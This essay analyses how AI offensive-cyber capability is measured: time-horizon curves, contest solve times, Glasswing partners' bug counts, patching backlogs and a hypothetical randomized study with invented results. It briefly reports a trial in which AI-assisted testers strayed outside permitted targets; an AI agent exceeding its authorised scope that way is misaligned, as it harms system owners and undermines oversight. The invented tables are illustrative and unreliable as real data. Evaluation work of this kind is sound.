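Contests compare people and agents using one set of targets on one occasion. A time horizon summarises a model's performance across many tasks as a single number, the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR developed the method for software tasks, and several groups have since applied it to hacking.

Evaluators first give every task a human time, then run the model on all of them and fit a curve to its successes and failures. The curve comes from item response theory, which exam designers use to place questions and students on the same scale. With t for the expert's time, it can be written as

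P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵃ).

P is the chance that the model succeeds at a task of length t, h is the horizon, and a describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. The model succeeds 80% of the time at tasks of length h / 4^(1/a). A model with a horizon of three hours has an 80% horizon of 45 minutes if a is 1, but 11 minutes if a is 0.5. Published horizons are therefore comparable only if they use the same success rate.

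The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures time horizons at an 80% success rate. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI timed human experts on over a third of its tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. AISI gives models 2.5 million tokens per task, and under these conditions Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that horizons were doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it estimated that they had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024.

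Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then proved too capable for the tasks to measure well. The longest task takes an expert about 12 hours. Only six take eight hours or more, and those estimates rest on few human timings. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth too once AISI removed the token limit. Without that limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon. For the best models of 2026, the horizon has become mostly a lower bound set by the length of the longest tasks.

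Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, worked with ten professional security experts on a set of 291 tasks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that, with two million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex succeeded half the time on tasks that take an expert about three hours. With ten million tokens, the length of task on which GPT-5.3 Codex succeeded half the time rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5.

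Raising the token budget can thus increase a model's apparent ability more than threefold, but some of that increase may come from giving the model a second attempt. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the study, describes the larger budget as a rerun of the tasks that the model had failed. If a model has a 50% chance of solving a task, repeating its failures with no extra tokens would raise its success rate to 75%. To isolate the effect of the budget, Lyptus would have to rerun every task with ten million tokens, including those the model had solved.

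A time horizon for people depends on money rather than tokens, so a comparison could give people and models the same budget in dollars. In one set of AISI tests with a limit of 50 million tokens, runs cost around $10 on average and always less than $60. An expert paid $60 an hour would cost $630 for a 10.5-hour task. Stopping a model after $2 or $10 makes results comparable between models, but it has little to do with how much a sensible buyer would spend before giving up.

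### From a horizon to hours saved

A horizon of 10.5 hours does not mean that the model saves an expert 10.5 hours. Suppose the expert always lets the model try first and does the task by hand if it fails. With c for the time needed to set up the attempt and check the result,

expert's time with the model = c + (1 − P) × t.

For a 10.5-hour task with a 50% chance that the model succeeds (P = 0.5) and 30 minutes of setup and checking (c), the expert spends 5.75 hours on average, a time saving of 45%. For a six-minute task that the model almost always solves, the same half-hour would make the work much slower. The saving also assumes that failure is obvious, as it is in a capture-the-flag challenge, where the model either retrieves the hidden string or doesn't. A search for unknown flaws has no such signal, so c can grow to hours.

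Human time is also an imperfect guide to difficulty. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, reports results on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges that involve finding new flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the elite ones. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 14%, 15% and 17% on the first three levels. Success should fall at each level if the labels describe difficulty for AI, but the older model's success rate rose slightly. AISI likewise notes that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly. A horizon averages over these differences, so it may be a poor predictor of how a model will do on a particular job.

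### Why first-solve times are a poor average

Evaluators who can't afford to time experts often use solve times from past contests. Cybench records how long the first team took to solve each challenge, up to about 25 hours for the hardest. Peters (2025) used those times, along with AI-assisted estimates for most other tasks, and found a time horizon of only six minutes for the best models of mid-2025.

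Those models came out about ten months before the ones Lyptus tested. Lyptus estimates a recent doubling time of 5.7 months. At that rate, six minutes should have grown to about 20 minutes, but Lyptus measured about three hours. The ninefold difference presumably comes mostly from method. Peters allowed each model one attempt and at most 15 to 25 tool calls. In reply to a reader, Peters agreed that first-solve times could also explain a significant part of the difference.

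If the "human time" recorded for a challenge is the time of the first team to solve it, it will tend to fall as more teams enter, even though the challenge is no easier. Suppose 100 teams could solve a challenge in a median time of four hours, with about two-thirds of them taking between 2.2 and 7.3 hours. The fastest team will typically need about 55 minutes. With 1,000 such teams, the fastest will typically need about 35 minutes.

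If the human time recorded for every task is a quarter of what a typical expert needs, a model's measured time horizon will also be a quarter of what it should be. The same error makes people look too good in a direct contest. An agent that takes an hour seems slower than "humans" if it is compared with the first team to finish, even if it beats 95 of the 100 teams. First-solve times are also hard to correct because they count from the start of the contest, so they may include hours the team spent on other challenges. They also ignore team size, so one hour may represent four people's work. If a contest's logs are available, the median time of all capable teams is a better baseline, provided it also accounts for the teams that never finished.

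### Clock time and labour time

XBOW published one of the best-known speed comparisons in 2024. Its hacking agent and the best of five professional testers each solved 85% of 104 web challenges. The tester had 40 hours, and the agent took 28 minutes. The ratio of the two times is about 86, which is easy to misread as a productivity gain.

The agent's 28 minutes are the time from start to finish. If it had worked on one challenge after another, it would have had about 16 seconds for each, so it almost certainly ran many copies at once. If a separate copy had worked on each of the 104 challenges for the full 28 minutes, the copies would have used about 48 hours of machine time, more than the human tester's 40 hours. The true figure is probably lower, since some copies would have finished early. The 40 hours were a time limit, and the tester may have solved most of the challenges well before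 the end.

Neither number measures labour time, the hours that people spend. For the agent, this includes setting up the run and reading the results. If that took two hours, the agent saved 38 of the tester's 40 hours, a 20-fold reduction in labour. If it took ten minutes, the reduction was 240-fold. A company waiting for a test before releasing a product cares about clock time, but its wage bill depends on labour time. Calculating the equal-budget ratio also requires the price of the machines.

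AISI made a similar comparison when it tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026. According to Digital Today, the model took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to solve a reverse-engineering task that might take a human expert about 12 hours. That makes the model about 70 times faster, but only on one task and against an estimated human time. In the same test, the model succeeded on an average of 71% of the hardest set of tasks, so it would have saved an expert no time on some of them.

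Counting completed steps can also overstate how much of the work a model has done. In AISI's simulated attack on a small company network, the best early run completed 22 of 32 steps (69%). AISI estimated that those steps would take a human expert about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack (about 43%).

### GPT-6.2 Astra and the missing human price

In December 2026, AISI reported the results of a much harder test in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The test used a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026) reports that the network took five months to design, build and secure, in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

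| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The headline figure of five hours comes from the fastest of the 12 runs, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. This is the first-solve problem again, but here it favors the AI, and $168 is a better guide to the cost of a typical attack. Succeeding in all 12 runs is strong evidence of reliability, though a true success rate as low as about 78% would still produce 12 straight successes 5% of the time.

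The test ran with OpenAI's safeguards switched off, so the results show what the models can do rather than what a member of the public could get them to do. The network also had no active defenders, and a configuration error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended.

AISI does not appear to have published a time or a price for human experts attacking the same network. At $60 an hour, $168 buys 2.8 hours of a professional's time, and at a consultant's rate of $2,250 a day it buys about 36 minutes. Anyone would be very unlikely to break into a network like this so quickly, since AISI put the human time for its small, weakly defended network at 14 hours. GPT-6.2 Astra is therefore almost certainly cheaper than people at this task, even counting a few hours of a specialist's time for setup.

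How much cheaper the model is depends on how professionals would do on the same attack. If one professional took 40 hours, that work would cost 14 times as much as the model at the salary rate and about 67 times as much at the consultant's rate. If most professional teams failed within any reasonable budget, there would be no ratio to report. Two consultants working for two weeks would cost about $45,000, so AISI could have several such teams attack Zero Energy for a few hundred thousand dollars.

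## Reading before-and-after figures from working security teams

Companies that use AI models on their own products can compare what they find now with what they found before. Their figures describe real software and real staff, which contests and timed tasks rarely do. But a before-and-after ratio measures the uplift from a model only if nothing else changed, and many other things changed in 2026.

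### Four claims and what came before

The best-known claims come from Project Glasswing, the early-access programme for Mythos Preview. The first three in the table appear in Anthropic's May 2026 update. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, quotes the fourth.

| Who | After | Before |
|---|---|---|
| "Several" of about 50 partners | Rate of bug-finding up more than tenfold | Not described |
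| Mozilla | 271 vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 150 | 22 fixed in Firefox 148, found with Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Cloudflare | 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and a false positive rate its team considers better than human testers' | No count, but Cloudflare was already using AI models |
| Palo Alto Networks | A year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks | A year of testing, of unstated size |

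None of the published accounts appears to give the hours people worked or the money spent on models in either period, so none of these claims yields an equal-budget ratio.

The tenfold figure is the vaguest. Anthropic could have written the same sentence if five partners had gained tenfold and the other 45 threefold. The figure is also a rate per month or per week, not per dollar, so a partner could also reach it by searching ten times as much with a tool no better than its old one.

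The Firefox comparison is more concrete, but it compares two AI searches, which differed in more than the newer model used in the second. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) describes the first, in which Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports over two weeks. By the second, Mozilla's own team had been working "around the clock" with frontier models since February. Willison (2026) quotes Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, advising other teams that they may need to "reprioritize everything else" to do the same. Some of the twelvefold increase, from 22 to 271, must come from this extra work. But the first search had already removed some of the easier bugs, which makes the second result more impressive.

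Monthly totals give different ratios again. According to Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026), Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox vulnerabilities in April, five times as many as in March and nearly 20 times the 2025 average of 21.5 a month. That implies about 85 in March, already four times the average. Without the 271 Mythos Preview findings, April's total would be 152, still seven times the average.

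Other AI models may account for part of that remainder, since Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) says they helped too. TechFeed's summary of the post attributes the sudden improvement in AI bug reports to better models and to Mozilla's improved techniques for steering them and filtering out noise. Mozilla has not said how much each contributed.

Cloudflare was already using AI in its "before" period. It began in 2025 by running ordinary coding agents on its code, found that they covered too little of it, and built a harness that typically has about fifty agents searching at once. It then used Mythos Preview to scan more than fifty code repositories and to improve the harness, so the model and the harness changed together.

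The false positive claim is a judgement by Cloudflare's team, which published no rate for either side. In the harness, a second agent tries to disprove each finding before it moves on. If Cloudflare compared the findings that survived this check with raw reports from human testers, the comparison was unfair to the testers, because nobody had filtered their reports.

Palo Alto Networks credits frontier models in general, including OpenAI's, with "a year's worth of effort" in three weeks. That suggests a 17-fold gain in elapsed time, but not necessarily a saving in labour. Suppose a normal year of testing consists of four two-week tests by two people, which is 80 working days. If 20 engineers spent three weeks running the models and checking the results, they used 300 working days, nearly four times as many. Readers also can't tell from the phrase how many valid findings either approach produced.

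### Epoch AI's count at 21 organisations

Epoch AI counted public CVE records to avoid relying on individual claims. At 21 notable organisations that used Mythos Preview, the number of high and critical vulnerabilities was 2.4 times the 2025 level in April (up 142%) and 3.6 times that level in May (up 262%).

Epoch AI relied on these counts because it could not settle the question with benchmarks. About fifteen benchmarks, which mostly measure how well models build exploits, put Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Epoch AI knew of no public benchmark still hard enough to distinguish the best models at finding vulnerabilities in source code.

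The spike looks like strong evidence for the new model, but spending rose at the same time. Divided equally among about 50 partners, the full $100 million of Anthropic's usage credits would be $2 million each, enough to hire a professional tester at $2,250 a day for nearly 900 days. In simplified form,

findings = spending × findings per dollar.

Free credits raise the first factor and a better model raises the second, but the CVE records show only their product. If findings grow with the square root of spending, a 13-fold increase in spending would produce May's 3.6-fold rise (3.6² ≈ 13) without any improvement in the model. The organisations have not published how much of the credit they used or what they spent on searches in 2025, so it is unknown whether spending rose that much.

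The effect of extra staff attention is even harder to separate from the effect of the model. A company that gets early access to a famous model, along with warnings that attackers will soon have something similar, is likely to move engineers onto bug-hunting. Those engineers would have found more bugs with the old model too, and perhaps with no model. Epoch AI therefore left open how much better Mythos Preview is at finding vulnerabilities on a fixed budget. It thought the model's advantage was probably more in producing fewer false positives and judging severity better, which saves people time.

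Cloudflare's experience supports this. When it ran other frontier models in the same harness, they found "a fair number of the same underlying bugs" but usually fell short when combining several small flaws into a working attack. This is the most useful evidence in the partners' accounts because the code and the harness were the same for every model.

"A fair number" is too vague to show how much Mythos Preview added. If the other models could find 80% of the 2,000 bugs, and nothing that Mythos Preview missed, the new model increased the total by a quarter. If they could find only 30%, it more than tripled the total. Cloudflare had also adapted the harness to Mythos Preview's strengths, which probably put the other models at a disadvantage.

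A model that is better at building exploits can also raise the count of serious vulnerabilities without finding any more bugs. Both Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks saw Mythos Preview combine low-severity bugs into high-severity attacks. If a company then raises the severity rating of one of those bugs, that bug enters a count like Epoch AI's for the first time.

### Old bugs, new habits and late records

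In November 2026, *AI Vulnerability Finding* (Schneier, 2026) quoted a claim that 3% of all critical software bugs in recorded history had been found in the previous month. A reader replied, very likely correctly, that most of these bugs had probably been there all along. This matters for any before-and-after ratio because a team can clear a backlog of old bugs only once.

Suppose a program contains 1,000 old bugs and its developers add 10 new ones each month. The security team finds 10 a month, so the total stays at 1,000. Then a new tool starts finding half of the remaining bugs every month, and the developers fix every bug it finds.

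| Period with the new tool | Found per month | Compared with before |
|---|---:|---:|
| First month | 505 | 50 times |
| Average of first three months | 299 | 30 times |
| Average of first year | 93 | 9 times |
| Twelfth month | 10 | Same |

The tool works equally well all year, but by the end of the year the team finds bugs no faster than it did before, because it can't find them faster than the developers create them. The lasting benefit is that about 10 bugs remain in the program instead of 1,000. A study that covers only the first month would exaggerate the permanent change in how fast the team finds bugs, and one that covers only the twelfth month would miss the benefit.

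Nearly all of the partners' figures from spring 2026 come from their first weeks with the model. Large numbers of fixes were still appearing in late November, when CESNET's *Overview of interesting vulnerabilities* listed 204 in one Chrome update and 318 in Atlassian's monthly bulletin. These could still come from a backlog of old bugs, since newer models keep making more of them findable and many products are getting their first thorough search.

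Public record counts also depend on how companies report bugs. In the advisory for Firefox 150, three CVE records cover 316 bugs, so a company that lists bugs one by one would look far worse for the same work. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports Anthropic's figure of at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities found through Glasswing between April and July. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that 93,450 CVE records had been published worldwide that year by 9 November. Most of the partners' findings therefore have no record of their own or do not have one yet. If companies start publishing records for a larger share of the bugs they find themselves, CVE counts will rise even if nobody finds more bugs.

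Records also appear late. By convention, researchers publish a vulnerability 90 days after finding it, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner. Some of April's records must therefore describe bugs found before Glasswing began on 7 April, although several partners had already been using Mythos Preview for some weeks. Many of the bugs found in May would not appear until the summer, so Epoch AI expected its counts to keep growing.

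Other tools arrived in the same months. OpenAI had its own programme for defenders, Daybreak, and several Glasswing partners were using OpenAI's models alongside Anthropic's. A rise that starts in April 2026 could be due to any of these tools.

The later Glasswing totals are no easier to interpret. The number of verified vulnerabilities rated high or critical rose from about 10,000 in May to more than 33,000 by October. But CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing* reports that the programme added about 150 organisations in June, roughly quadrupling its size. The October figure also comes from a survey that only some partners answered, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times as high. Without knowing how many organisations answered, nobody can tell whether the typical partner was finding bugs faster or more slowly than in May.

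### Adding projects that did not get the model

A difference-in-differences comparison can remove some of these problems. It measures the change in projects that received a new model, then subtracts the change over the same months in similar projects that did not:

effect = (treated after − treated before) − (untreated after − untreated before).

The figures in this invented example are validated findings per month. The third group gets the same extra money and staff time as the first but has to use last year's model.

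| Group | Before | After | Change | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| New model, extra money and staff | 20 | 80 | +60 | 4 |
| Neither | 15 | 30 | +15 | 2 |
| Old model, extra money and staff | 20 | 60 | +40 | 3 |

Findings rose fourfold in the first group, but they also doubled in the second, perhaps because of new public tools or because everyone started recording more bugs. Subtracting the second group's change from the first's leaves 45 extra findings a month.

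This assumes that, without the new model and the extra resources, the first group's monthly findings would have risen by 15, as the second group's did, to reach 35. Its 80 findings are then about 2.3 times that number. If the first group's findings would instead have doubled, as the second group's did, they would have reached 40, and the gain is twofold. Organisers should decide in advance which assumption to use and check it against earlier data. Subtraction is reasonable if the two groups' findings rose by similar numbers each month in 2025, but ratios are better if they rose by similar percentages.

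The twofold gain still combines the effect of the model with that of the money and staff that came with it. We can separate them using the third group, whose findings tripled while the second group's doubled. The extra resources therefore account for a factor of 1.5 (3/2). The new model accounts for the remaining factor of 1.33 (4/3), an improvement of about a third, compared with the fourfold gain in the headline.

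The calculation doesn't correct for the backlog of old bugs, which a new model may uncover in a burst that won't be repeated. To account for this, organisers can follow the projects for a year or separately count the flaws in code written since the study began. The calculation also fails if the first group was already about to improve for another reason, such as a new security chief. The untreated projects also have to stay untreated, which is difficult when Anthropic has been sending reports to hundreds of open-source projects that never joined Glasswing.

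Glasswing's expansion allows a rough version of this design. The organisations that joined in June could serve as the untreated group for April and May. Because Anthropic later selected them too, they are probably more similar to the first partners than randomly chosen companies would be, but many operate critical infrastructure rather than make software. The comparison would also need the dates on which each organisation found its bugs, because bugs are usually published more than two months after they are found. Even with those dates, it would measure the combined effect of the model and the free credits.

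### When patching is the limit

Finding a bug improves security only when somebody fixes it. If the people who fix bugs also have to read the reports, finding more bugs can reduce how many they fix.

Suppose a volunteer maintainer has 40 hours a month, and needs 15 minutes to read a report and two hours to fix a bug. With 15 valid reports a month, reading takes under four hours and fixing takes 30, so the maintainer fixes everything. With 100 valid reports, reading takes 25 hours and leaves time for seven fixes. The maintainer receives more than six times as many valid reports but fixes about half as many bugs. The maintainer could stop reading after the first 20 reports, but might then miss the worst bug.

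Patching has fallen far behind reporting in Anthropic's open-source figures. Between 22 May and 2 November 2026, the number of projects to which Anthropic had reported bugs rose from 281 to 680. The share of reported bugs that had been patched doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number still unpatched tripled from 1,499 to 4,458, because Anthropic reported about 650 bugs a month and only about 100 a month were patched.

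In June, Schneier wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that it was suspicious that maintainers had patched almost none of the vulnerabilities. In May, they had patched 75 of the 530 high or critical bugs Anthropic had reported. Anthropic gave three explanations at the time: most reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers normally get, some maintainers fix bugs without announcing it, and many are overloaded.

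The November figures show that the first explanation, the early date, was only part of the reason. By then, all 1,596 vulnerabilities reported by May were well past 90 days. Even if all 629 patches released by November had gone to those early reports, only 39% of them would have been fixed. However, the number of unpatched reports overstates the number of open vulnerabilities, because some reports are false, some describe bugs that maintainers have good reason to leave alone, and some may have been fixed quietly.

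VulnCheck gives a much lower count of 217 fixes, only 15 more than in September, while Anthropic added nearly 12,000 candidates over the same period. According to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), the counts differ because 217 is the number of entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while 629 is the number of reported bugs for which maintainers have released a fix. The ledger is a poor guide to timing because Anthropic updates it in occasional batches. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) notes that the ledger went without an update from May until about the beginning of September.

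Anthropic's duplicates, which jumped from 2 to 1,670, match its own other findings. The jump therefore does not show that other people are finding the bugs while Anthropic's reports wait, although VulnCheck also interprets it that way.

More careful reporting may raise the share of bugs that get fixed. KIberblick runs a small AI search and sends maintainers a reproducible proof with every finding. It says that 80% of its 120 findings in 15 projects have been fixed. It averaged eight findings per project, close to Anthropic's 7.5, so the higher rate doesn't come from sending each project fewer reports. But the projects may have been easier to work with, and 15 is a small number. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund for securing open-source software. That money could also help, so any later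 rise in patches will have another possible cause.

Companies that own their code are less limited in how much they can repair, because they can assign paid staff to the work. Mozilla made 423 fixes in one month, two-thirds as many as Anthropic's reports to 680 open-source projects had led to by November. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product for businesses, customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. A rise in findings is therefore a better sign of improved security at such companies than in volunteer projects.

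A released patch protects only the users who install it, and a hurried one can do damage. Cloudflare let the model write some of its own patches, and a few fixed the original bug but broke something else the code depended on. Cloudflare also warns that teams now trying to patch within two hours of a vulnerability's publication have to skip tests that take a day. A before-and-after study should therefore report the number of bugs found, the number of fixes that still work a month later, and the share of users who have installed them.

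## A worked design for a fair comparison

The study in this section is hypothetical, and its results are invented. It is designed to measure how much current AI agents add to the work of professional bug-hunters on real software.

The targets are 17 software projects in current use. Four arms search the same frozen version of each project, and each arm has $20,000 per project to cover its full cost. The budgets below are based on assumed costs of $2,250 a day for a professional and $500 to check one report.

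| Per project | People, ordinary tools | People with agents | Agents, current model | Agents, older model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Search or supervision by people | $13,500 (6 days) | $9,000 (4 days) | $2,250 (1 day) | $2,250 (1 day) |
| Model usage | – | $3,000 | $8,250 | $9,750 |
| Setup, machines and ordinary tools | $3,500 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Checking reports | $3,000 (6) | $6,000 (12) | $7,500 (15) | $6,000 (12) |

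Six days of work, split between two people over three days, is too little time to learn a browser's code. The projects should therefore be fairly small, say 20,000 to 100,000 lines of code, and the result will be weak evidence about much larger ones.

Each arm pays for the checking of its own reports, so an arm that submits everything suspicious has less of its budget left for searching. In the penetration-testing trial by Yu and colleagues, reviewers judged 411 candidate findings from the assisted testers and 139 from the others, or about 1.3 and 1.2 candidates per accepted finding. The assisted testers' reports needed more checking almost entirely because they contained more accepted findings, and a fee per report is a fair way to charge for that.

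### The steps in order

Before anyone searches, the organisers publish a dated plan with one main comparison (people with agents against people with ordinary tools) and one main measure (validated findings for $20,000). The plan also specifies the duplicate rule, the severity weights and the exact model versions.

Naming one main comparison in advance matters because results can reverse by chance. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) reports two runs of the same experiments on AI vulnerability discovery. For GPT-5.5, the main change under test appeared to hurt in the first run (−17 against the baseline) and to help in the second (+5). Researchers choosing what to report after seeing the results could have picked either one.

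Next, the organisers list perhaps 60 projects whose maintainers agree to receive reports. They use audit history to sort these into heavily, moderately and barely searched groups, then draw six, six and five projects at random from the respective groups. They also run a pilot on three other projects to check whether people can find anything in three days. The pilot should rule out only projects that are too easy or too hard for everyone. In *The Unbearable Randomness of Fuzzing*, Zhang, Malmain and colleagues recommend using pilots to pick targets on which fuzzers clearly differ. That is sensible for ranking fuzzers, but an uplift study that kept the projects on which AI had done well would exaggerate the uplift.

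Thirty-four professionals then form 17 two-person teams of similar strength. Yu and colleagues graded their testers on four levels of experience and paired similar people before randomising, and the same grades would work here. Each team searches two different projects, one with agents and one without. The organisers number the projects and teams at random. Team 1 searches project 1 with ordinary tools and project 2 with agents, team 2 does the same with projects 2 and 3, and so on until team 17 takes projects 17 and 1. Each project therefore has one team searching it with agents and another without. About half the teams, chosen at random, do their search with agents first.

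Everyone works on supplied machines that record the screen, hours worked and tokens used. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that people in a control group can use commercial AI after hours. Teams should therefore learn a project's name only on the first morning, and at the end they should answer an anonymous questionnaire about whether they kept to the rules.

The machines also need network controls that keep agents inside the test environment. In the trial by Yu and colleagues, 15 of the 20 assisted testers went outside the permitted targets, compared with 2 of the other 20, although everyone had the same written scope.

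A blind panel then judges the reports. As soon as the panel confirms a serious flaw in live software, the organisers tell the maintainers privately, without waiting for the study to end. They ask the maintainers to hold the public fix until all arms have finished with that project, which should take no more than a month. If attackers are already using the flaw, the maintainers release the fix at once and the organisers drop it from every arm's count. The organisers send the maintainers the remaining findings at an agreed pace, with duplicates merged and steps to reproduce each one.

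### How many projects the study needs

The measure for each project is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the assisted team's validated findings to the unassisted team's. It is about 0.69 if AI doubles the findings, about −0.69 if AI halves them, and 0 if AI makes no difference.

Let r be the typical ratio that the study should be able to detect, and s the standard deviation of the logarithms of the ratios. s measures how much the ratio varies from project to project, whether because the projects differ or because one team got lucky. If s = 1 and the typical ratio is 2, about two-thirds of projects will have ratios between 0.7 and 5.4.

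The average of n logarithms has a standard error of s/√n. To pass a conventional test at the 5% level, the measured average must lie at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For an 80% chance of passing, the true value has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond that, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. So ln r = (1.96 + 0.84) × s/√n, which rearranges to

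n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / (ln r)².

With s = 1, detecting a twofold difference takes 17 projects, and detecting a 1.3-fold difference takes 114. The 17-project version costs 17 × 4 × $20,000 = $1.36 million, and the 114-project version costs $9.12 million. The three-project pilot adds $240,000. These figures exclude the organisers' time.

Doubling s quadruples the number of projects needed. Yu and colleagues' results allow a rough check of its value. The assisted tester found more in 18 of their 20 matched pairs. If the logarithms of the ratios within pairs are normally distributed, their mean is about 1.28 standard deviations above zero. Taking the ratio of average findings (15.3 to 5.6) as typical gives an s of about 0.8, and taking the ratio of medians (14 to 2) gives about 1.5. Because those pairs were individuals attacking one network, s = 1 is only a reasonable starting guess for teams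 on different projects. The pilot can show whether it is badly wrong.

Seventeen projects is also close to the minimum. An exact calculation for a sample this small adds about two more. The stricter threshold of 0.005 in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* raises the number to 28 and the price to $2.24 million. If one team finds nothing on a project, the logarithm is undefined, so the plan needs a fallback, such as adding half a finding to both counts on every project.

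### Why agents need repeated runs

Fuzzing researchers faced the problem of lucky runs long before agents existed, because fuzzers choose their inputs partly at random. *SoK: Prudent Evaluation Practices for Fuzzing* (Schloegel, Bars and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 150 papers and found that 55% used fewer than ten trials in at least one experiment and 63% used no statistical test. It recommends running at least ten trials or calculating beforehand how many are needed.

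A standard statistical test can be useless when there are very few runs. If one fuzzer covers 1,000, 1,001 and 1,002 branches of a program in three runs, and another covers 1,205, 1,207 and 1,208, the Mann–Whitney test can't confirm the seemingly obvious difference. The test compares only the order of the results, and with three runs each, every result from one fuzzer would beat every result from the other one time in ten even if the two were equally good.

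More runs don't always produce a stable ranking. Zhang, Malmain and colleagues examined nine repetitions of a comparison of 11 fuzzers, each planned with 20 runs per fuzzer. On 21 of the 22 targets, the ranking changed between repetitions. On curl, one fuzzer beat another on 25 May 2021 and lost to it four days later.

Repeated AI searches of the same code can report similar numbers of flaws but not the same flaws. In *The History Is the Detector*, Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026) scanned the same version of Pillow, an image library, ten times with the same small model. Each run reported between 125 and 147 suspected flaws. Together the runs reported 243 different ones, of which 56 appeared in all ten runs and 55 in only one. On average, three runs together found 76% of the 243, and five found 86%.

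Other tests also show that results vary between identical runs. In *Patch-to-PoC* (2026), an agent reproduced 56 of 100 known Linux kernel bugs in one run and 52 in a second, for a total of 63 different bugs. Further attempts on the failures added only one more. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) found no model that gave consistent results over three identical runs.

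In the constructed study, the $8,250 for the current model pays for ten runs of $825 each. The runs don't share notes, and the organisers record which run found which bug. They score the arm on the combined list and use the differences between runs to see how much luck contributed.

The older model gets the same full-cost budget, not the same number of runs. In Wu and colleagues' test, one run of the small model cost about $161 and one run of GPT-5.5 about $900. Five runs of the small model would cost less than one run of GPT-5.5 and would produce about 208 suspected flaws, compared with 127 for GPT-5.5. Nobody confirmed those flaws, so the advantage in real vulnerabilities could be much smaller.

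Repeating runs also can't uncover vulnerabilities that the harness never passes to the model. The old version of Pillow contained 21 vulnerabilities that became public later, and the harness passed on only five of them. The model found four of those five in ten runs, but more runs would not have found the other 16.

Repeated runs also cannot replace additional projects. A hundred runs on one project measure precisely how the agent does on that project, but not on others. If half of s² comes from luck and half from real differences between projects, removing all the luck would reduce the required number of projects only from 17 to 9.

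### Reading the results

These are the invented totals for all 17 projects. The ratios compare each arm with people using ordinary tools, and the brackets give 95% intervals.

| | People, ordinary tools | People with agents | Agents, current model | Agents, older model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Reports | 102 | 204 | 255 | 204 |
| Validated findings | 85 | 170 | 153 | 119 |
| Found by no other arm | 25 | 55 | 35 | 10 |
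| Full cost per validated finding | $4,000 | $2,000 | $2,200 | $2,900 |
| Equal-budget ratio | 1 | 2.0 (1.2–3.3) | 1.8 (0.9–3.5) | 1.4 (0.8–2.6) |
| Cost per project to reach 5 findings | $20,000 | $8,000 | $9,000 | $13,000 |
| Equal-output ratio | 1 | 2.5 (1.3–4.8) | 2.2 (1.0–4.9) | 1.5 (0.8–2.9) |

The main result is the equal-budget ratio of 2.0 for people with agents. Its interval excludes 1, so agents very probably help these teams. But the interval ranges from a modest gain to more than a tripling, so "AI doubles output" would be an incomplete summary.

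Agents with minimal supervision found nearly as many bugs, but their interval includes 1. They did very well on some projects and badly on others, so 17 projects are too few to show they beat people in general.

The current model found about 1.3 times as many bugs as the older one in the same harness. Even if the two models' results vary together, so that s is only 0.6 for this comparison, the interval is about 0.9 to 1.7, so the study doesn't show whether the current model is better at all.

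The unassisted teams, using ordinary tools, found 25 bugs that no other arm found. Suppose that they and the assisted teams both found another 10 that both agent arms missed. A firm that replaced its unassisted testers with agents would then miss 35 of the 85 bugs those testers find. Some of this difference is luck, since a second unassisted team would also have found bugs that the first one missed. Yu and colleagues saw something similar in a real trial, where no one in the assisted group found 16 of the unassisted group's 62 distinct findings.

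To calculate the cost of reaching five findings, the organisers add up what each arm had spent when it submitted its fifth valid report, including the fees for every report until then. They can't do this for ten findings because the unassisted teams averaged five before running out of money, so any figure for what ten would have cost them is an extrapolation. To calculate the interval for the ratio, the organisers can draw 17 projects at random from the original 17, allowing repeats, and recalculate the ratio, doing this several thousand times. Schloegel, Bars and colleagues also recommend this method, called the bootstrap.

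### Three objections and three cheaper designs

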